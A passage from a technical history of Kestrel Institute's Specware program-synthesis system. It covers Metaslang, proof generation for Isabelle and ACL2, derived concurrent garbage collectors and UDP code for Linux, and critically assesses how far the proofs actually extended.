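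Colimits take near-linear time to compute, so a computer can join a large diagram quickly. This is useful, but the people at Boeing spent their time writing specifications and proving things about them, and faster colimits would not have shortened either task. Williamson says category theory handles complexity better than VDM or B does, but he reports no trial comparing Specware with either method.

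One part of Kestrel's work did use more advanced mathematics. Early versions of Specware computed the colimit as soon as the user had drawn a diagram, which flattened the design. Suppose an operating system has its virtual memory as a parameter, and the virtual memory has its paging policy as a parameter. McDonald and Anton explain that after the colimit, the user had no simple way to recover these layers. They proposed keeping the diagrams, and even diagrams of diagrams, and computing the colimit only at the end. For this they needed left Kan extensions, a general way to carry information from one diagram to another of a different shape. A direct implementation of nested diagrams would also have taken exponential time, so they represented the layers by opfibrations, in which one category serves as an index to another. These are advanced constructions but not necessarily deep theorems, so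 they don't contradict Smith's remark, though they go well beyond the simple merging of symbols that produces the colimit of ordinary specifications.

### Metaslang

By March 2001 Kestrel had rewritten Specware almost entirely in a new language, Metaslang. Like Slang, Metaslang uses higher-order logic, with subtypes and quotient types, but it is also a functional programming language, so developers write axioms and executable functions in the same notation. It also has polymorphic types, so one definition of lists works for elements of any type. In Slang, a developer would have made lists of integers by using a pushout, a kind of colimit, to fill in a parameter, so polymorphism replaced some routine uses of colimits.

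Kestrel Institute's *Specware 4.1 Release Notes* announce code generation in Java and C as well as Lisp, and replace the word "sort" with "type". The release also provided complete axioms for the types and operations in the basic libraries, including the integers. Earlier versions had assumed a fixed meaning for some of these.

The following specification describes samples of a signal. It is a simplified and renamed version of one in Lechowicz and Kokar's *Composition, Equivalence and Interoperability* (2007), a study of software radios.

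```
Samples = spec
  type Sample
  op silence : Sample
  op mix : Sample * Sample -> Sample
  op heard? : Sample -> Boolean
  def heard? x = x ~= silence
  type Heard = (Sample | heard?)
  axiom mixing_order is
    fa(a : Sample, b : Sample) mix(a, b) = mix(b, a)
endspec
```

The symbol "~=" means "is not equal to", and "fa" means "for all". Heard is the subtype of samples for which the predicate heard? is true. The axiom states that the order of mixing makes no difference, but the specification does not define mixing.

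As with Slang, only constructive definitions can become complete code, and a definition is constructive only if everything it uses is constructive. Nothing here is constructive, since even heard?, which has a definition, depends on the undefined type Sample. Kestrel Development Corporation says that definitions containing "for all" or "there exists" are never constructive. Equality tests are constructive for integers and strings but not for functions, because comparing two functions could require trying infinitely many arguments.

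To make the example executable, a developer can import Samples into a second specification and define Sample as the integers, silence as 0 and mix as addition. Lechowicz and Kokar refined their example this way. The method is convenient, but the imported axiom remains an axiom, so the morphism from Samples to the integer version leaves nothing to prove. If the developer defined mix as subtraction by mistake, the morphism would still be formally correct, but the new specification would be inconsistent. The bit-vector refinement avoids this because its author specifies the vectors independently and then has to prove that the set axioms hold for them.

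### Import, substitution and colimit

Each specification, morphism or diagram in Metaslang is a unit, which other units can refer to by name. The simplest way to combine specifications is import, which copies an earlier specification into a new one that can then add to it.

Substitution replaces something that a specification has already imported. Lechowicz and Kokar specify an adder that imports their general samples. The morphism MorphInt maps general samples to integers, so `Adder[MorphInt]` is an adder for integers. A second morphism gives an adder for complex numbers. Lechowicz and Kokar call substitution "a simplified form of colimit operation". It is the pushout that applies a library refinement, in the common case where the classification arrow is an import.

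A full colimit takes more work because the user has to name the nodes of a diagram, assign a specification to each and give a morphism for every arrow, but the specifications can have different vocabularies. Lechowicz and Kokar build partial orders from the same pieces as Smith, except that in their antisymmetry specification the type is X and the relation is binOp. The colimit merges X with E and binOp with le, and keeps both names for each. This textbook example is the only colimit in their paper. They used imports and substitutions for the radio components.

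### SNARK and the software radios

Specware passed proof obligations to external theorem provers, and version 4.2 came with SNARK, a prover from the research institute SRI International. From version 4.1, it could first try a quick procedure for linear inequalities and call SNARK if that failed. Kestrel Development Corporation's manual for 4.2 lists three uses for such tools: verifying a refinement, simplifying an expression, and deriving a refinement such as quicksort from a specification of sorting. That release fully implemented only verification, so in 2009 Specware still had no finished version of the semi-automatic algorithm design that Kestrel had pursued in KIDS and Designware.

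Lechowicz and Kokar, at Northeastern University in Boston, wanted radios to exchange software. A radio that lacked a requested component would try to build a substitute from the components it had, and would then need to prove that the substitute did the same thing as the original. SNARK proved, for example, that a module computing a × (b + c) is equivalent to one computing a × b + a × c. It also proved that two designs for a quadrature modulator, a circuit that combines two signals on one carrier wave, are equivalent, as are two multiply-and-add units with built-in delays.

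These proofs were easy. The arithmetic example follows from the definitions and one axiom, and the other two only require expanding definitions. The modulator example also shows that a proof can succeed for a doubtful specification. One design uses a component named as a 90-degree phase shifter, while the other takes the complex conjugate of the carrier, which reverses the sign of its phase. These operations differ for most phases, so the two designs can be equivalent for all inputs only if the "phase shifter" actually computes the conjugate. SNARK could prove that the modules were equivalent, but not that either was a correct modulator.

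Lechowicz and Kokar could reason about delays but not generate code for them. A delay has to remember its previous input, and they could not implement that in a purely functional language. They called the practicality of the approach "debatable" because it depends on a theorem prover, and SNARK handles only first-order logic, so it cannot handle some of what a developer can write in Metaslang. The latest version of Specware at the time also had an experimental link to the higher-order prover Isabelle. They had not tried it but expected it would probably cause significant problems too.

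## Generating code together with its proofs, 2010 to 2026

In 2009, a developer using Specware made a refinement first and then had to prove it correct, either with a prover such as SNARK or by hand. Between 2010 and 2015, Kestrel extended the system so that it generated the proof while calculating the refinement. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded the work through its CRASH programme, for which Kestrel generated garbage collectors, and its HACMS programme, for which Kestrel generated network code.

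### Metaprograms and their proofs

The developer now writes a specification and a metaprogram, which is a script that lists the transformations Specware should apply, in order, and the theorems each may use. Specware runs the script without further help. Each transformation turns the current specification into a more concrete one and, if Kestrel has equipped it to do so, also produces a proof that the new specification refines the old one. Kestrel Institute announced the first version of the scripting language in the release notes in *Specware 4.2.10*.

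One transformation, rule merging, turns a list of separate cases into nested tests. Green, Kimmell and colleagues explain it with three cases in *Generating Proof-Carrying Code for the UDP Protocol*. A and B are conditions, st is the state before the operation and st′ is the state after it.

```
C1:   A  and      B  and  α(st, st′)
C2:   A  and  not B  and  β(st, st′)
C3:   not A          and  γ(st, st′)
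```

Suppose the operation receives a network packet, A means that the packet passes a security check, and B means that its checksum is right. Then α describes delivering the packet, β discarding a damaged one and γ turning away a forbidden one. The whole specification is "C1 or C2 or C3". People can read and check each case by itself, but the list doesn't say which condition a program should test first. Rule merging produces a single nested if-expression, laid out here as a tree of tests:

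```
test A
  true:   test B
            true:   α(st, st′)
            false:  β(st, st′)
  false:  γ(st, st′)
```

If A and B both hold, C2 and C3 are false, so "C1 or C2 or C3" reduces to α, and so does the nested expression. The other combinations work the same way. The transformation records its choice of branches as a tree, and Specware fills in a proof template for each node. If the developer forgets C3, no outcome is possible when A is false. The transformation can then derive A as a precondition, which callers have to satisfy. With many conditions the number of branches can become very large, so Kestrel merged some groups of cases separately and used heuristics to choose the next condition.

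Most other transformations rewrite expressions one equation at a time. If Specware rewrites a to b, b to c and then c to d, it saves the theorems that justified a = b, b = c and c = d, and writes them as a script for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The script names the theorem for every step, so Isabelle can check the proof without searching for one.

Specware works out the proof obligations separately, from the morphism, and Isabelle checks that the script proves them. Isabelle should therefore reject the script if a transformation is faulty, so a certification authority doesn't have to trust the transformations. The authority still has to trust the program that translates the obligations into Isabelle's logic, because an error in the translation could make Isabelle accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

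The translator to Isabelle took longer to build than Kestrel expected, according to the CRASH project's final report, *Synthesis of Concurrent Garbage Collectors* (Smith, Westfold and colleagues, 2015). Isabelle has no subtypes defined by a predicate, so the translator had to insert each predicate into the formula as a condition. This moved other parts of the formula, which could break proofs that located an expression by its position. Isabelle also requires a type to be defined as soon as it appears, but refinement relies on leaving types undefined until late. When Kestrel switched to the 2013 version of Isabelle, it had to repair the proofs of 10 to 15 theorems per specification.

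### Specifying programs that change memory

Garbage collectors and network code constantly overwrite memory, but Metaslang is a purely functional language with no notion of state, which is why Lechowicz and Kokar could not generate code for a simple delay. Kestrel took its solution from coalgebra, a branch of mathematics that describes systems by their observable behaviour.

A developer defines an ordinary type, such as lists, by stating how to build its values. For a coalgebraic type, or cotype, the developer instead names observers, which are operations that read from the state, and describes each change to the state by its effect on them. For example, adding an arc from x to y in a graph leaves the set of nodes unchanged and adds y to the successors of x. The specification doesn't fix what the state consists of. At the end of the derivation, a transformation called finalizeCotype gathers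 the observers that need storage into a record and writes the code to update it. Another transformation, globalization, turns the record into a global variable that the program overwrites in place. This is safe only if the program never needs an old state and a new one at the same time.

Cotypes also solved a problem with the older method of refining sets into lists. A garbage collector repeatedly takes a node from a set, and any node will do. But a mathematical function must give the same result for equal sets, and "take the first element" gives different results for [x, y] and [y, x] even when both lists represent the same set. It can still be a function on states, because two states can store the same set as different lists. Kestrel could therefore specify "some element of the set" and refine it to "the first element of the list".

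### Four families of garbage collectors

A garbage collector finds and frees memory that a running program can no longer reach. In *Formal Derivation of Concurrent Garbage Collectors* (2010), Pavlovic, Pepper and Smith derived the upper levels of several collectors on paper and only sketched the data structures. In the CRASH project (September 2010 to September 2015), Kestrel used Specware to carry such derivations through to code.

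The specification treats memory as a graph, with memory cells as nodes and pointers as arcs. The roots are the nodes that the program can reach directly, for example from its stack. For any set of nodes R, let

F(R) = roots ∪ {successors of nodes in R}

The nodes that the program can reach form the smallest set R for which F(R) = R. A mark-and-sweep collector finds this set by marking nodes one at a time. If M is the set of marked nodes, the workset W = F(M) \ M contains the nodes that the collector has reached but not yet marked. When W is empty, the collector can recycle every unmarked node.

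This algorithm comes from the library. The developer supplies a classification arrow, and a pushout fills in the details, as with Smith's greedy algorithms. Three data-structure refinements in the mark-and-sweep derivation also come from the library, so pushouts account for four of the derivation's roughly 25 to 30 steps. Most of the other steps are calculations by transformations.

The workset W is harder to maintain if the program keeps running during the collection. Suppose a root a points to b, and b points to c. The collector marks a, which leaves b in W. The program then adds a pointer from a to c and deletes the one from b to c. When the collector marks b, it finds no successors. Because it has already processed a, it never reaches c, and it recycles a cell that is still in use. A transformation called Observer Maintenance prevents this error by calculating, from the definition of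 W, how each operation must update W. An operation that adds a pointer from x to y must also add y to W if x is marked and y is not. In the example, c therefore enters W when the program adds the pointer from a. Pavlovic and colleagues showed that a concurrent collector may still overlook some garbage, but it can collect it in the next cycle.

Kestrel obtained the other three families by editing existing metaprograms. A copying collector moves live cells to a new area, which changes their addresses. The live graph must therefore stay isomorphic to the original, keeping its shape under a one-to-one change of addresses. Enforcing this requirement produced the main copying steps. The generational collector copies in one direction, from an area for new cells to an area for old ones. The reference-counting collector counts the pointers to each cell and adds a cell to the free supply when its count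 falls to zero. Observer Maintenance derives the updates to the counts.

Over 65% of the metaprogram text stayed the same, word for word, through these changes. To go from a mark-and-sweep collector to a copying collector, Kestrel kept 15 steps, modified 6, deleted 3 and added 1. This is good evidence for reuse within a family of algorithms that solve the same problem, but weaker evidence for reuse when requirements change, because the collectors shared one specification.

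For the mark-and-sweep collector, Specware generated over 33,000 lines of proof, which Isabelle checked. The total may include repetition because some transformations had to repeat earlier steps. Smith and colleagues call the marginal cost of the proofs "effectively zero". That is reasonable for rerunning a finished metaprogram, but somebody first had to prove the library theorems, build the translator and make each transformation produce proofs.

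When the project ended, the globalization transformation still emitted no proofs, although it introduces shared memory, where concurrent programs can interfere with each other. Smith and colleagues gave a general argument that a program running alongside a garbage collector behaves as it would alone until memory runs out. They were still working on a complete specification of the combined system and on linking it to the derivations.

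The finished collectors were in Common Lisp, and the C code was still in progress. Kestrel tested them with a program that creates garbage at random. Early versions produced garbage themselves because their functional updates copied data instead of overwriting it. With a memory of a million nodes, the system allocated and collected 42,000 nodes a second in August 2012, 200,000 in November, and about 300,000 by the end of the project. Smith and colleagues give no comparable figure for a handwritten collector, so it is hard to judge how fast these rates are.

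Smith and colleagues report that work on mark-and-sweep alone left about 25 folders of variant specifications and metaprograms before the final derivation. They say that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra and his co-authors found their concurrent collector only after many flawed attempts, whereas it emerges naturally from Kestrel's transformations. But Kestrel still needed those 25 folders even though it knew the algorithm in advance.

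Kestrel made several of the revisions for performance. It had originally specified a node's outgoing pointers as a set, following the usual advice to start as abstractly as possible. Efficient code needed each pointer to keep a fixed identity while its target changed, and no refinement could add that later, so Kestrel had to rewrite the specification. Finding a general way to steer derivations towards fast code remained an open problem.

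A side project, Flex, explored a theorem prover that would transform its own code, time the new versions on a test suite and look for the transformations that made it faster. Kestrel's prototype proved more of the test problems as developers added optimisations, but the developers still chose the transformations themselves.

### UDP code for Linux

The goal of HACMS was secure software for networked devices, and DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems* describes a plan to synthesise code from executable formal specifications. Kestrel worked on TCP/IP, the family of protocols computers use on the internet. Green and colleagues report results for two Linux kernel functions that receive and send packets using UDP, one of its simpler protocols.

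Their specification lists what can happen to an incoming packet. Normally it goes into the queue of a socket, the endpoint through which a program receives data. If no socket matches, the computer may return an error message, and it drops packets with a broadcast address or no source. Rule merging combines six cases for queuing a packet into nested tests of the security policy, the checksum, whether the socket can accept the packet and whether a program is currently using the socket.

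The printed output appears to contain a mistake. If a program is using the socket, the operation adds the packet to a backlog, then frees the packet's memory and returns −1, as it does for a rejected packet. Linux's own backlog stores a pointer to the packet, so freeing the packet would leave the backlog pointing to freed memory. Unless Kestrel's backlog operation makes a copy, the error is in the specification, and rule merging would carry it into the code and still produce a valid proof.

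Green and colleagues measured both functions in lines of text.

| | Receiving | Sending |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 740 | 2,200 |
| Metaprogram | 500 | 1,067 |
| Generated Metaslang | 1,025 | 2,470 |
| Generated Common Lisp | 2,300 | 3,000 |
| Generated C | 220 | 955 |
| Generated Isabelle proof | 9,300 | over 20,450 |

Kestrel's developers wrote about 5.6 lines of specification and metaprogram per line of C for the receiving function, and 3.4 for the sending function. Kestrel argues that the extra work is worthwhile over a family of related programs. A rough estimate based on the garbage collectors assumes that a new version of the UDP code would need no new specification and would reuse 65% of the metaprogram. Each new version would then take 175 new lines for receiving and about 370 for sending. The total written by hand would fall below the total amount of C after 5 versions of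 the sending function, or after 24 versions of the receiving function, which is more than most projects need.

Line counts are a crude measure of effort, though, and ordinary C comes without a proof. Pavlovic and colleagues point out that verifying a serious garbage collector with an interactive prover may take thousands of lines of proof script. By comparison, 1,240 handwritten lines that produce a working function and 9,300 lines of proof would be well worth writing if the proof covered the C code.

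*Generating Proof-Carrying Code for the UDP protocol* (Smith, 2014) reported proofs for the first half of the transformation sequence. The sequence ends with more than twenty steps that turn Metaslang into C. Among other things, these steps remove pattern matching, which C lacks, and make the state global. In October 2015 Smith and colleagues wrote that the transformations that make the state global and translate to C still emitted no proofs. Kestrel Institute's *HACMS Project* describes proofs generated "during the transformation process" but does not state whether they ever reached the C code.

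Developers could also insert C text where Metaslang had no equivalent, such as for C's operator for taking a variable's address. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that such text may create problems for verification, but the specification at least shows where it is.

Smith says the generated C runs in the Linux kernel, and Green and colleagues call it "plug-compatible", so it was a working replacement for existing functions. Neither they nor Kestrel's project description reports that anyone deployed it.

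### ACL2 and the public release

Kestrel built most of Flex in ACL2, a theorem prover whose language includes an executable subset of Common Lisp. Specifications, programs and proofs can all use that language, which avoids the translation that had caused so much trouble with Isabelle.

In *Software Synthesis with ACL2* (2015), Kestrel's Eric Smith presents a version of Specware's specifications and morphisms for the ACL2 prover. An operation related to the pushout applies a divide-and-conquer theory to sorting and yields merge sort. ACL2 normally accepts axioms about an undefined function only if the user supplies an example that satisfies them, which would mean writing the implementation before refining the specification. Smith instead makes every axiom and theorem conditional on a "witness predicate", so a contradictory specification can't make the rest of ACL2's logic inconsistent. The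 last refinement replaces this predicate with "true".

APT is Kestrel's later toolkit for ACL2. According to Kestrel Institute's *Automated Program Transformations*, the user chooses each transformation and supplies the key theorems, and ACL2 checks the generated proofs. Users can also work in the opposite direction, turning existing code into a more abstract form to verify it. Kestrel's description doesn't mention morphisms or colimits, but APT can apply algorithm schemas, which Specware did with pushouts.

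*Isomorphic Data Type Transformations* (Coglio and Westfold, 2020) describes APT's tools for changing data representations. For example, a finite set can become an ordered list without duplicates. Neither this representation nor a bit vector needs a quotient type. *Syntheto* (Coglio and colleagues, 2022) describes a typed language with a notebook-style interface, added to make APT and ACL2 accessible to more people.

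Kestrel Institute's *Our Research* calls APT the institute's latest development in general-purpose synthesis. It also lists ATC, a tool for "verified C code generation" from ACL2. ATC addresses the code generation step, which Specware's proofs had not covered by 2015.

Specware is still available from a public GitHub repository, which is linked from Kestrel's Specware page. On that page, which carries a 2026 copyright date, Kestrel advertises more than 40 transformations and code generation in Common Lisp, C, Java and Haskell. According to the January 2016 README in a mirror of the repository, the required version of Isabelle is Isabelle2016, and older versions will not work. The repository has no packaged releases, so users may have to build Specware from source. The manual for the transformation language in Kestrel Institute's *Specware Documentation* is still marked "Under Construction".
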